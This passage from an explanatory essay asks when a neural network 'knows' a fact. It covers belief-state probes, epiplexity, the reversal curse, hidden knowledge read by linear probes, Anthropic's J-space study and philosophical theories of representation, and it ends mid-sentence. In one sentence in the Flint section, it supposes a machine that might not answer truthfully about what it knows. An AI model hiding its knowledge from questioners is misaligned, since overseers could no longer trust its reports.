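The two results may be compatible. In Abdullah X's process the hidden state changes at least 30% of the time, compared with 10% in Mess3, so the beliefs depend mostly on the last few tokens, which random layers preserve. He also stopped training as soon as a network's loss was within a small margin of the best possible, which may have left little time for finer structure to develop.

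His experiment also shows why a shuffled control is not enough to show learning. In another test, he sorted the activations into four groups and checked how well movements between the groups matched the hidden state's true movements. In the easy version, the error was 0.114 for the trained network, 0.120 for the untrained network and 0.379 after shuffling. Shuffling breaks the link between the activations and the input, so beating the shuffled control shows only that the link exists. Training made a clear difference only in the medium version, where the error was 0.221 with training and 0.271 without it.

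### Processes that appear only in the prompt

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for belief states in six ordinary language models with up to 9 billion weights. Each prompt was a sequence of 20,000 letters generated by one of 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them designed for the study. The language models' predictions stopped improving after about 5,000 to 10,000 letters. Linear probes on the last 5,000 positions recovered the correct beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the language model and process. Shuffled and random beliefs both scored very low.

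Part of that success came from recent letters rather than from the particular process. Balcells and colleagues also gave the models sequences in which each letter depended at most on the previous one. In three of the four families of processes, the activations still predicted beliefs based on the full process surprisingly well. Activations on sequences from the full process did better in most cases, and the size of the advantage roughly followed the theory's prediction. On the four main examples, the model Qwen3.5-9B's own predictions were only about as good as those of an observer who used just the last 4 to 11 letters.

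The weights of these models contain a general ability to pick up a process from examples. They can hardly contain the processes themselves, because researchers invented those after the models were trained. The details of each process come from the prompt and appear in the activations. So a network's activations can correctly track a process other than the one that generated its training data.

Nobody has a list of the correct hidden states for ordinary text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used SAE latents to search large pretrained language models for arrangements like the triangle. It tested whether each candidate helped predict the text and whether changing it had the expected effect. Only one candidate passed both tests.

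### When the process is simpler than the network

In these experiments, a good predictor has to infer Mess3's current state from the letters, whereas Mess3 moves from state to state without any such inference. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* repeats a murder-mystery example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. A reader who can predict the murderer's name must have worked it out from the clues, but the author may have chosen the murderer first and added the clues later.

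AlphaZero, a game-playing program that David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2018, is a more extreme case. It started with the rules of chess and no human games, and learned by playing against itself. It became much stronger than any human player, and its network takes up megabytes. It seems obvious that the network learned a great deal about chess, but the standard measures imply that it learned almost nothing.

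Suppose the rules, the training program and a 64-bit random seed together take up a million bits, and the trained weights take up 500 million. If the run is exactly repeatable, the Kolmogorov complexity of the weights is at most about a million bits, and their entropy is at most the seed's 64 bits. Self-play doesn't raise either figure, because the games come from the same program.

These results are correct for an observer with unlimited computing power, who could work out perfect play from the rules and would not need AlphaZero's network. Everyone else has to run the program for thousands of hours on specialized chips to get the weights. Kolmogorov complexity leaves out this running time because it measures only the program's length.

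### Structure for an observer with limited time

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* proposes a measure that limits the running time. It uses a *two-part code*, which describes data by sending a program that predicts the data and then the corrections needed to recover the data exactly. The best program P* is the one that minimizes

|P| + average of log₂ (1/P(X))

among all programs that run within a time limit T. Here |P| is the program's length in bits, and P(X) is the probability it gives to the data X. The length of P* is the *epiplexity* of the data. The second term, for the same program, is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that still looks random to an observer with that much time.

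Suppose the data consist of a million bits, and only three programs are worth considering:

| Program | Speed | Program length | Corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every bit as a coin toss | Fast | 100 bits | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,100 bits |
| Apply many rules of thumb | Fast | 50,000 bits | 620,000 bits | 670,000 bits |
| Simulate the process exactly | Slow | 5,000 bits | 600,000 bits | 605,000 bits |

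An observer with enough time to run the simulation should choose it, so for them the data have an epiplexity of 5,000 bits and a time-bounded entropy of 600,000 bits. An observer without enough time has to use the rules of thumb, which take a longer program, so for them the same data have an epiplexity of 50,000 bits.

The measure also separates structure from randomness. The output of a good pseudorandom generator has nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because no program can predict it better than chance within a practical time limit. The same is true of an untrained network's weights if such a generator produced them.

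Like epiplexity, usable information limits the decoder, but it measures how well the decoder can predict a chosen property. Epiplexity measures the length of the predicting program, which doesn't require choosing a property first.

This suggests that a player with limited time, such as AlphaZero, needs to store strategy that isn't explicit in the rules. This is an explanation, not yet a measurement, because the definition assumes a fixed source of data, but AlphaZero's games changed as it improved.

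### Estimating epiplexity from a loss curve

Nobody can search through every program, so the researchers consider only neural networks. Storing all the weights would exaggerate the program's length, so they describe the training run instead. The simplest estimate adds up how much worse the network predicted each new batch of data during training than the finished network does:

epiplexity ≈ Σ [log₂ (1/Pᵢ(zᵢ)) − log₂ (1/P_final(zᵢ))]

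Here zᵢ is the data at step i and Pᵢ is the network just before it trains on them. The estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final level. Suppose a network needs an average of 8 bits per token for the first thousand tokens, 5 for the next thousand and 4 for the third, and the finished network needs 4 throughout. The estimate is then 4,000 + 1,000 + 0 = 5,000 bits. Random data give an estimate near zero because the loss never falls. Very simple data also give a low estimate because the loss falls almost at once.

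The estimate is a rule of thumb and isn't guaranteed to be an upper limit. A stricter method trains a second network on tokens that the first one generates, and counts the bits needed to specify those tokens to somebody who has only the second network. This method is typically 2 to 10 times slower. The rule of thumb tends to give estimates several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

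### Three rules of eight bits each

One experiment used *elementary cellular automata*. These are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, so eight bits specify an update rule.

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
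| Rule 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 54 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The researchers started with random rows of 64 cells and applied one of three rules 48 times. They trained a transformer to predict the final row from the first, using 100 million tokens for each rule. The first row determines the final row, so an observer with unlimited computing power has no uncertainty about the final row under any of the rules.

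Under rule 15, each cell becomes the opposite of its left-hand neighbour, so 48 steps only shift the row. The transformer learned this quickly, and both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low. It made no progress on rule 30, so time-bounded entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity was almost zero. Rule 54 differs from rule 30 in only two of its eight entries, but the transformer's loss on it kept falling slowly throughout training. Its time-bounded entropy was moderate and its epiplexity was high.

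Rule 54 produces patterns that travel along the row and collide, and the researchers suggest that the transformer learned to recognize these patterns as a shortcut. If so, it learned much about the rule's consequences without necessarily learning the eight bits that define the rule. The researchers then trained another transformer to write out the intermediate rows. With little computing power, it did worse than the direct predictor. Above a certain amount, it suddenly did better and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because the transformer had found the short rule and was applying it repeatedly.

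Another experiment tested whether a network can learn a procedure that the generating program does not contain. The program drew a random table of the probabilities that each of eight symbols would follow any given symbol, and used it to generate 512 symbols. The transformer received the sequence and the table, but with the entries for some of the symbols missing. The program only looked up probabilities, but to predict well, the transformer also had to estimate the missing ones from the symbols it had already received. Its final loss matched the best that a predictor could achieve by combining lookup and estimation. Epiplexity was higher when part of the table was missing than when the transformer received all of it or none of it, since in those cases it needed only one of the two procedures.

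### What epiplexity leaves out

Every epiplexity estimate depends on the time limit, and in practice also on the type of network and how well the researchers tuned its training. A high estimate may mean only that training missed a shorter program, as the direct predictor apparently did with rule 54. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, the researchers prove that the epiplexity of some data sources grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. This minimum grows very slowly, so the evidence for much larger amounts comes from trained networks. With the same amount of computation, web text had a higher estimated epiplexity than chess game records, and small photographs had the lowest, with more than 99% of their information counted as random.

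Epiplexity also doesn't identify which structure a network has learned. Two networks could each hold a million bits of structure, one about chess openings and the other about French grammar. The researchers trained one transformer on chess games with the moves before the final position, and another on the same games with the final position first. Working out the moves from the final position is harder, and the position-first order had higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, the position-first network was clearly better at judging which side was ahead, but about equally good at finding the best move in chess puzzles.

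## When does a network know a fact?

A network can learn a lot of structure and still fail to produce a particular fact when asked. An object can also carry information about something without knowing anything. For example, light that bounces off the Earth disturbs electrons in an orbiting rock. The rock's exact state therefore has enormous mutual information with what people are doing below, but nobody would say that the rock knows what they are doing.

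Alex Flint's *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers* is part of a series on how to tell, from physics alone, whether knowledge is accumulating in some part of a system. Flint would be mildly concerned if a robot vacuum cleaner stored its sensor readings, and much more concerned if it turned them into a sophisticated model of human psychology. He wants a test that doesn't rely on questioning the machine, because it might not answer truthfully.

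### Four attempts at a definition

Part of a system can accumulate knowledge about the rest without coming to resemble it, so the simplest idea of knowledge, resemblance, does not cover every case. A paper chart comes to resemble a coastline as a sailor draws it, but a chart in a computer's memory is a pattern of electric charges that looks nothing like a coast.

Mutual information doesn't require resemblance. Suppose a computer with a camera finds an object in a shipping container and records its position. If we repeat this with the object in many different places, the contents of the memory will vary with the position, whatever code the computer uses. But the state of the computer's case will vary with it too, because light from the object also strikes the case. A lot of other light strikes the case as well, so anyone who doesn't know about that light can learn little about the object from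 the case. However, distinguishing the case from the memory in this way makes the amount of information depend on the observer.

Flint next counts only the information in a *digital abstraction layer*, a grouping of a system's detailed physical states in which the current group is enough to predict the next one. The electrons in a memory cell can be arranged in countless ways, but the computer's next step depends only on whether each cell is high or low. Similarly, the atoms at each position in DNA form one of four bases, so each position holds 2 bits. The marks that stray light leaves on a rock don't belong to any such layer, so they no longer count.

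This definition excludes the rock but still gives the wrong result for recordings. Suppose one vacuum cleaner stores a week of raw video, and another reduces the same video to a short model of when people are at home. By the data-processing inequality, the model can't hold more information about the household than the video does, and it almost certainly holds less. The definition therefore ranks the vacuum that only stored video above the one that inferred when people are at home.

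In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, Flint looks at what knowledge does. He imagines a go-kart whose computer plans each turn from camera images, and a simpler one that drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects its course. As a kart enters a right turn, we freeze the world and replace the turn with a left one. The planning kart has already committed to turning right, so it does worse than if it had approached the left turn normally, taking, say, 14 seconds instead of 10. The simpler kart is slower, but it takes 20 seconds with or without the swap, so by this test it had no knowledge of the turn. Giving the simpler kart a hard drive that records every sensor reading doesn't change its driving, so the test correctly doesn't count the recordings as knowledge.

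In Flint's counterexample to this test, a ship's crew charts a coast, and then the ship sinks with the chart aboard. Nobody ever acts on the chart, so by this test there was no knowledge on board, even though a visitor would have seen an accurate chart. A reader replied that the same reasoning applies to the go-kart's hard drive, since somebody could retrieve that too. The reader suggested separating how much information a thing contains from how easily a particular agent can extract it.

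Usable information is defined relative to a class of decoders chosen in advance, which creates a similar distinction. A navigator can read the shape of a coast from a chart at once, but might need months to work it out from 10,000 hours of video.

Flint was not satisfied with any of his four definitions. For neural networks, the reader's suggestion seems the most useful, because under it anyone who calls a fact available must also say who can get at it. If only a researcher with special tools can extract a fact from a network, the fact is available to the researcher. To say that the *network* knows the fact, we need evidence that it is available to whatever produces the network's answers.

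### Conditions from philosophy

A statement must also be true for a person to know it. Philosophers traditionally added that the person must believe it and have a justification for it, but in 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that these conditions are not enough. In a well-known example of the problem, a man sees what looks like a sheep in a field and concludes that there is a sheep there. The animal is a dog, but a real sheep is standing out of sight in the same field. His belief is true and justified, but he is right only by luck.

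Dretske tried to solve this problem by replacing justification with information. *Knowledge and the regularity theory of information* (1990) calls his account a model of knowledge as "information-based belief". Roughly, someone knows that there is a sheep in the field if the information that there is one causes the belief. The man's belief comes from a dog, so it isn't knowledge. On this account, knowledge requires both information by association and a belief that depends on it.

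In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) turned five philosophical accounts of knowledge into conditions for a language model to know something. By their definition, a model believes a statement if its confidence in that statement is high compared with the alternatives. They illustrated some of the accounts by asking Llama-3-8B-Instruct about the statement that platypuses are mammals.

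| Account | What it requires | Result for Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| True belief (Crispin Sartwell) | The model also believes everything that follows, and nothing that conflicts | Fails |
| Justified true belief | The model can give sound reasons, or researchers can trace the belief to a source | Passes |
| Knowledge as basic (Timothy Williamson) | The statement is in the model's store of known facts | Not tested |
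| Intellectual virtue (Linda Zagzebski) | The model arrived at the true belief only by aiming at the truth | Not tested |
| Useful prediction (J. L. Austin) | The belief leads to mostly correct beliefs about relevant matters | Passes |

Llama-3 answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs. It failed the strictest condition because it also answered that mammals do not lay eggs, which conflicts with its other answers. Most people would probably fail too, since "mammals don't lay eggs" is a normal thing to say about mammals in general. Nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs. A mathematician can accept a set of axioms without believing every theorem that follows from them. The weaker condition, which covers only relevant matters, is more reasonable. Fierro's group asks, for example, whether a model can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami without knowing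 that he lives in Miami.

Fierro and colleagues attribute the justified-belief account to Robert Nozick, but he is better known for a different condition, that the person would not believe the statement if it were false. A language model probably meets this condition for the capital of Germany. If the capital were Bonn, the training text would give Bonn as the capital, and so would the model. The model would not meet the condition for a true rumour that websites would have repeated even if it were false.

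Researchers have often used a much simpler test, in which a model counts as knowing a fact if it correctly completes one sentence, such as "The capital of Germany is". Fierro and colleagues point out that a model may complete this sentence with "Berlin" but a reworded version with "Hamburg". A single correct answer therefore can't show that the fact is reliably available.

The group also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a third computer scientists. Only 11% of the philosophers said that the language models of the time knew things, while 54% said they did not. The computer scientists were almost evenly split, with 34% saying yes and 31% no. Both groups were more likely to say that such models *could* know things in theory. The survey was small, but it suggests that people who agree about what a model does may still disagree about whether it knows anything. The experiments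 are easier to interpret if we ask what kind of access the model has to the fact.

### Memorized text that cannot answer questions

In a paper before the one on facts per weight, Allen-Zhu and Li trained language models on similar biographies of 100,000 invented people. They then trained the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. The models had been trained on the biographies of the people in the test, but not on questions about them.

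When the training data had only one biography of each person, always in the same words, a model could memorize the text and still fail almost every question in the test. More training on questions about the first half of the people didn't fix this. When the data described each person in several ways, with the sentences in different orders, the models answered most questions about the second half correctly.

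Suppose the only training text about one person is "Anya Forge was born on 2 October 1996. She studied at MIT. She worked for Meta." To predict "Meta", a model can use the entire passage before it, including the birth date and the university, so it doesn't have to learn to predict the employer from the name alone. The question "Who did Anya Forge work for?" gives only the name, so the model may be unable to answer. If the training data also includes versions of the text with the employer right after the name, the model has to connect the two directly.

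Evidence from probes supports this explanation. In models trained on varied biographies, a nearly linear probe could read a person's attributes from the activations at the name, whereas in models trained on a single version, the information was spread over other words in the passage. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that varying the biographies of only some people, as the web does for celebrities, made facts about the others easier to extract, apparently because the models had learned to attach facts to names generally.

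A model that has memorized a text word for word can score the maximum number of bits for it without being able to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of about 2 bits per weight reflects a stricter standard, because it is based on facts that models could be trained to extract.

### Facts that work in only one direction

A model trained on varied wordings of a fact may still recall it in only one direction. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the *reversal curse*, in which a model that learns "A is B" fails to learn "B is A". They trained GPT-3 and an early Llama model on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". The models could not say who had composed *Abyssal Melodies*. In one test, GPT-3 gave the right name about 97% of the time when the question followed the order of the training text, and almost never when the order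 was reversed. For the reversed questions, the correct name was no more probable than a random one.

The researchers also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It named a celebrity's parent correctly 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but had trouble naming Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This test is less controlled than the one with invented people, because far more text mentions the celebrity first than the parent first.

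Although mutual information is symmetric, the effect of training depends on the order in which a fact is stated. Training a model to predict each next token in "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" adjusts what it produces after "Tom Cruise's mother" but doesn't directly adjust what it produces after "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son".

The weights still contain the information needed for the reverse answer. Somebody with only the model and a list of 1,000 celebrities could ask for the mother of each and see which answer is "Mary Lee Pfeiffer". The model can be said to contain the reverse fact for a user willing to run this search, even though it can't produce it when asked directly.

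The failure also depends on whether the fact is in the prompt or only in the training data. If the prompt contains "A is B", models can generally work out "B is A", because the activations for both names are available at the same time.

In a companion paper on manipulating knowledge, Allen-Zhu and Li found the same weakness in models trained on their invented biographies. Models that could give a person's birth date could almost never name the person from the birth date and other details. In 2024, Olga Golovneva and colleagues trained models on text in both normal and reversed order, keeping names intact, and these models did much better on reversed questions. So the curse comes from how training presents facts rather than from a fixed limit on what the networks can learn.

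These experiments used models that are now old. They are good evidence that next-token training can store a fact in only one direction, but they don't measure how often current models fail. A newer model may have learned from text that states the fact in both orders, or it may write out possible answers and check each one before replying.

### Correct answers that a model doesn't give

A person may fail to recall a name but recognize it at once in a list. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for a similar gap in language models. Their measure of knowledge doesn't depend on a single answer. It takes every pair of one correct and one incorrect candidate, and counts how often the correct one gets the higher score:

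K = pairs with the correct answer ranked higher / all pairs

The score can come from the model's output or from its activations. If a method that uses the activations ranks the answers better than any method that uses only the output, the model has what the researchers call *hidden knowledge*.

The study asked three models with 7 to 9 billion weights about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The candidates for each question were the model's most likely answer, 1,000 more answers sampled from the model, and the correct answer if it was missing. Another language model judged which candidates were correct. Two of the output-based scores used the probability that the model would generate the candidate. A third was the probability that the model would reply "True" when asked whether the candidate was right.

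The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's activations after the model had processed the question and a candidate answer. The researchers trained the probe on other questions, mostly ones the model answered correctly. The probe could therefore learn to recognize correct answers from the activations, but could not learn the answers to the test questions.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table gives the scores for Google's Gemma 2 9B.

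| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | Almost 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | Almost 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

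Gemma would usually have answered "BMW", and it never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. But when asked whether "Volvo Buses" was correct, it gave "True" a probability of 98%. It gave "True" the same probability for "BMW Group", so it could not choose between the two answers this way. Only the probe ranked both correct answers above all the wrong ones.

The example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the question contains the word "Volvo", and a rule that favoured candidates containing it would also have ranked every pair correctly. The overall results are stronger. The probe gave a higher average K than any output-based score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

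Comparing the network with an untrained one matters less for facts than for grammar, because the wording of a question doesn't usually reveal the answer, such as who manufactured a bus. If it doesn't, a probe that ranks answers correctly on new questions must be using something that training put in the weights.

In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The probe still ranked the added correct answer above every wrong one in some of these questions, which made up 9% of the total. The share fell to 7.2% when counting only those where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

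Luck could explain some of these cases, but probably not most of them if the model gave many different wrong answers. A random ranking would put the correct answer above 20 wrong ones once in 21 attempts, which would produce about 2.7 of the 9 percentage points. With 100 wrong answers, it would produce about 0.6.

The hidden knowledge was of limited practical use. The models' most likely answers were correct 21.2% of the time on average. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 generated raised this to 23.7%. Accuracy rose to 32.0% when the researchers made sure the correct answer was among the candidates, so much of the problem was that the models often did not generate it at all.

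Gekhman and colleagues say that a model in this position "knows" the answer. It is safer to say that the model's activations distinguish the right answer from the wrong ones once somebody supplies it. A linear probe, which is a very weak decoder, can read this distinction from the activations but couldn't read it from the rock. In the extreme cases, though, the probe picks the answer and the model fails to. The group did not test larger models, so the gap could be a very different size in current systems.

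### Does information have to be communicable?

One side in the spider debate held that information has to be communicable, as a blueprint is. This is too strict as a test of all knowledge, since most cyclists know how to ride but can't explain how they keep their balance. The requirement is more plausible for facts, because we normally expect someone who knows a fact to be able to state it.

The requirement that a network be able to state a fact it knows is ambiguous. A model might be able to recite a biography it has memorized but not answer a question about the person's employer. It has communicated the fact in one sense, because a reader can find the employer in the recited text. We have to decide whether the model must be able to state a fact in some circumstances, when somebody asks for it, or whenever it uses the fact.

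Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied which of a model's internal states it can put into words. They worked at Anthropic, mostly with the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect what the model writes now or later:

J = average of ∂h′/∂h

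Here h is the list of activations at the chosen layer, and h′ is the list at the final layer, for the same token or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts. Multiplying J by h and then applying the model's normal output step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.

Averaging separates a general tendency to say a word from an effect that occurs in only one context. Suppose a small change raises the score of "soccer" by 0.6 in one prompt and lowers it by 0.3 in each of two others. The average effect is zero, so the change doesn't count under the lens. A change that raises the score by 0.2 in all three prompts does count, because its average effect is 0.2.

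The lens gives one direction in the activations for each token. Gurnee's group uses the name *J-space* for the states that can be built from a few of these directions, typically no more than 25. At every layer they measured, the J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the activations.

In one experiment, researchers asked Sonnet to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "soccer", and Sonnet answered "Soccer". The researchers then swapped the amounts of the soccer and rugby directions in the activations and left everything else the same. If the amounts were 5 and 1, for example, they became 1 and 5. After the swap, Sonnet's answer changed to rugby.

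This result is partly built into the method, since the lens selects directions that affect the output. A harder test compared the part of a concept inside the J-space with the part outside it. The researchers recorded Sonnet's activations when it was about to describe a concept, subtracted the average for other concepts, and split the remainder into these two parts. The part inside the J-space made up 6–7% of the variance. When they swapped concepts using this part, the new concept entered the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. When they used the part outside, adjusted to the same size, the new concept did so in 5%. This smaller effect disappeared when they stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

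The activations can contain much more about a concept than the model can report. A probe might easily find the concept in the part of the activations outside the J-space, but that part has almost no effect on what the model reports thinking of.

Another experiment shows that reportability depends on the task. The researchers gave Sonnet an unfinished passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When asked which word came next, Sonnet answered "unacceptable", a suitable adjective, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the lens. When asked what part of speech came next, Sonnet answered correctly, and words related to "adjective" appeared in the lens while it processed the passage. Sonnet used the grammatical property in both cases, but put it in a reportable form only when the question required it.

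This would satisfy someone who requires a model to be able to communicate what it knows when asked, but not someone who requires the information to already be in a communicable form whenever the model uses it. The second requirement seems unreasonable, because people also follow rules of grammar without naming them.

The J-space may also be the best available evidence that a single internal state can serve many purposes. According to Anthropic, once "France" is active there, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. But the J-space doesn't hold all of the model's knowledge, and the model can state some facts without using it. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, Claude still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts, but it had difficulty with more complex reasoning.

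The lens covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, although Gurnee's group describes extensions for longer phrases. A word's absence from the lens therefore does not show that the model could not express the idea. The comparison with a "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes selected information available to many processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop that theory, commented on the work in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* after exchanges with one of the researchers. The group was still revising its report in response to such questions. It takes no position on whether Claude has experiences, and information can be available for report whether or not Claude has them.

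### What "knows" can claim

The criteria below for saying that a network "knows" a fact run roughly from the weakest to the strongest, but a network that meets one doesn't necessarily meet all the weaker ones. For example, models could recite the biographies they had memorized even though a simple probe could not find the facts at the person's name. Gekhman's probe, in contrast, found answers that the models never gave.

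1. **Some decoder could recover the fact, with enough effort.** The rock meets this standard for human affairs. So does a model with the reversal curse, since a user can find Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son by asking about every celebrity in turn.
2. **A simple decoder can recover it.** The hidden answers in Gekhman's study belong here, because a linear probe ranked them first once somebody had supplied them.
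3. **The network can reproduce it in a familiar context.** Allen-Zhu and Li's models did this with biographies that they had seen in only one version.
4. **The network can answer a direct question about it.** The models trained on varied biographies did this for people they had never been asked about.
5. **The network can use it in other directions and draw relevant conclusions.** Berglund's models failed to reverse what they had learned. Llama-3 drew some correct conclusions about platypuses but contradicted itself about eggs.
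6. **The fact or concept is available across many tasks, including saying what it is.** "France" in Claude's J-space is the closest example, though it is a concept active during one conversation, and the facts about France still have to come from the weights.

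## Does the network use the information, or only the person who decodes it?

A linear probe can pick out correct answers that a model never gives, so the network may not use the information a researcher reads from its activations. In the simplest case, a network has two units that each copy a different input, and the output layer gives the second unit a weight of zero. A probe can read the second input from the activations without error, but deleting the second unit would not change the output.

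### Conditions for a representation

Machine-learning researchers often call any list of activations a "representation", but philosophers of cognitive science usually reserve the word for an internal state that stands in for something and helps to explain what the system does. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that a system can have high mutual information with some feature of its surroundings even if none of its states represents that feature.

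Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a property:

1. **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
2. **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
3. **Misrepresentation:** the activations for a particular input could get the property wrong.

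In one of her invented examples, BERT wrongly judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that BERT took "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation makes sense only if some state in BERT normally distinguishes nouns from verbs, affects the judgement, and was wrong this time. A successful part-of-speech probe supports only the first of these claims.

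Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature. The state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto. A driver who navigates by the map exploits its information about the streets, but someone who can only use it to soak up spilled milk does not. The map also carries information about which ink the printer had in stock, but it doesn't represent the ink, because the driver's use of the map has nothing to do with ink.

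Harding's third criterion requires that misrepresentation help explain why a system fails. Yetman leaves it out, arguing that an accurate map can make a driver fail reliably if the driver lines it up with the compass the wrong way round, and that a map that is right only about the highways can serve a driver who never leaves them. These examples show that error and failure are different, but not that a state could represent something without being capable of error, since the highway map is still wrong about the side streets.

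### Why Dretske's information cannot be wrong

Many philosophers think the possibility of error is essential to representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and sees it as a cat. If the person's mental state applies only to cats, it is mistaken when paper causes it.

This kind of error doesn't occur with natural signs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of Colleen, whose spots mean she has measles only if she does, whereas the sentence "Colleen currently has measles" keeps its meaning when it is false.

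Dretske built this feature into his definition, which *Some Offhand Commentary on Fred Dretske's Knowledge and the Flow of Information* quotes. A signal r carries the information that s is F when

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, but P(s is F | k) < 1

where k is what the receiver already knows. If a signal carries the information that there is a dog outside, then there is a dog outside. A state whose content is the information it carries can therefore never be wrong. *Informational Theories of Content and Mental* adds that in nature it is extremely hard to find one state that makes another certain.

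Imagine a "dog detector" in a brain or a network, and 100 occasions on which something might set it off:

| What is outside | Occasions | Detector active |
|---|---|---|
| A dog | 20 | 18 |
| A fox | 5 | 2 |
| Neither | 75 | 0 |

When the detector is active, the probability of a dog is 18/20. Dretske's definition requires a probability of 1, so the detector doesn't carry the information that there is a dog. The probability of "a dog or a fox" is 1, so it does carry that information, and it is right all 20 times, even though we wanted to call two of those times mistakes. Jerry Fodor named this the *disjunction problem*, because under a theory based on causes, we can always turn an error into a truth by adding its cause to the content with an "or".

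Dretske's answer was a learning period. A teacher makes sure that only dogs set off the detector during training, and the detector acquires the function of indicating dogs. After training, if a fox sets it off, the detector has made an error. Fodor objected that no clear line separates learning from having learned. He also pointed out that a fox would have set off the detector if one had appeared during training, so we could equally well conclude that the learner had learned "dog or fox". If we rule this out because the teacher meant "dog", we rely on the teacher's intentions, which already have the kind of content the theory is supposed to explain.

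Fodor's first objection is weaker for an artificial network because a training run has a last step, although someone may start another run later. His second objection fully applies when the training photographs include no foxes. An engineer who only wants to know whether a classifier is making mistakes can rely on what people meant by the labels, but this doesn't help a philosopher who wants to explain meaning without presupposing it.

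Fodor's own solution was *asymmetric dependence*. Foxes set off the detector only because dogs do, so if dogs stopped setting it off, foxes would stop too. The reverse isn't true, which is why the detector means "dog". Critics replied that a microelectrode could set off the detector whether or not dogs did. Researchers do much the same to artificial networks when they add a vector to the activations.

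Others reject the demand for certainty. Suppes considered it Dretske's central mistake, though not a fatal one, in *Probability and information*. Scarantino and Piccinini (2010) argue in *Information Without Truth* that the main notions of information in cognitive science and computer science allow a signal to have information that something is so even when it isn't. In *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, Sober, Shapiro and Roche observe that misrepresentation is obviously possible if a belief's content is whatever it correlates with positively. In the table, an active detector raises the probability of a dog from 0.2 to 0.9, so it could mean "dog" and be wrong twice. But it also raises the probability of "a dog or a fox" from 0.25 to 1. Correlation allows error but doesn't determine which content is right, so Sober, Shapiro and Roche look for circumstances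 in which natural selection would favour the narrower belief.

The problem affects interpretability research too. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue on a web forum, describes a network with a direction for "horse" that is sometimes active on a picture of a cow at night. A researcher looking for a direction active only on horses might reject this one, or decide that it represents a mixture of things, when the network has made a mistake. The dialogue suggests asking what training optimized the direction for, which is the teleosemantic answer. A commenter proposes looking at an observer's predictions instead. If the observer confidently expects to see a horse when somebody switches on a flashlight, the classification was a mistake. If the observer thinks brown fur and black-and-white patches are equally likely, the state may mean "horse or cow at night". The commenter's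 proposal is easier to test, because a researcher can measure what the later layers do with a state without reconstructing its history.

### Removing a property

Behaviour alone can't show which internal states a system uses. In one of Yetman's examples, Maha has to collect her children from school, but she has never driven there from where she is now. If she arrives home with the children, she may have used a map. But she may also have tried one route after another until one worked, or turned right out of habit and happened to reach the school. We would have to look inside her car or her head to find out.

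*Amnesic probing*, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes a property from a network's activations and measures how much worse the network does. The researchers first train a linear probe for the property. If the probe reads the direction w, they remove that direction from the activations h:

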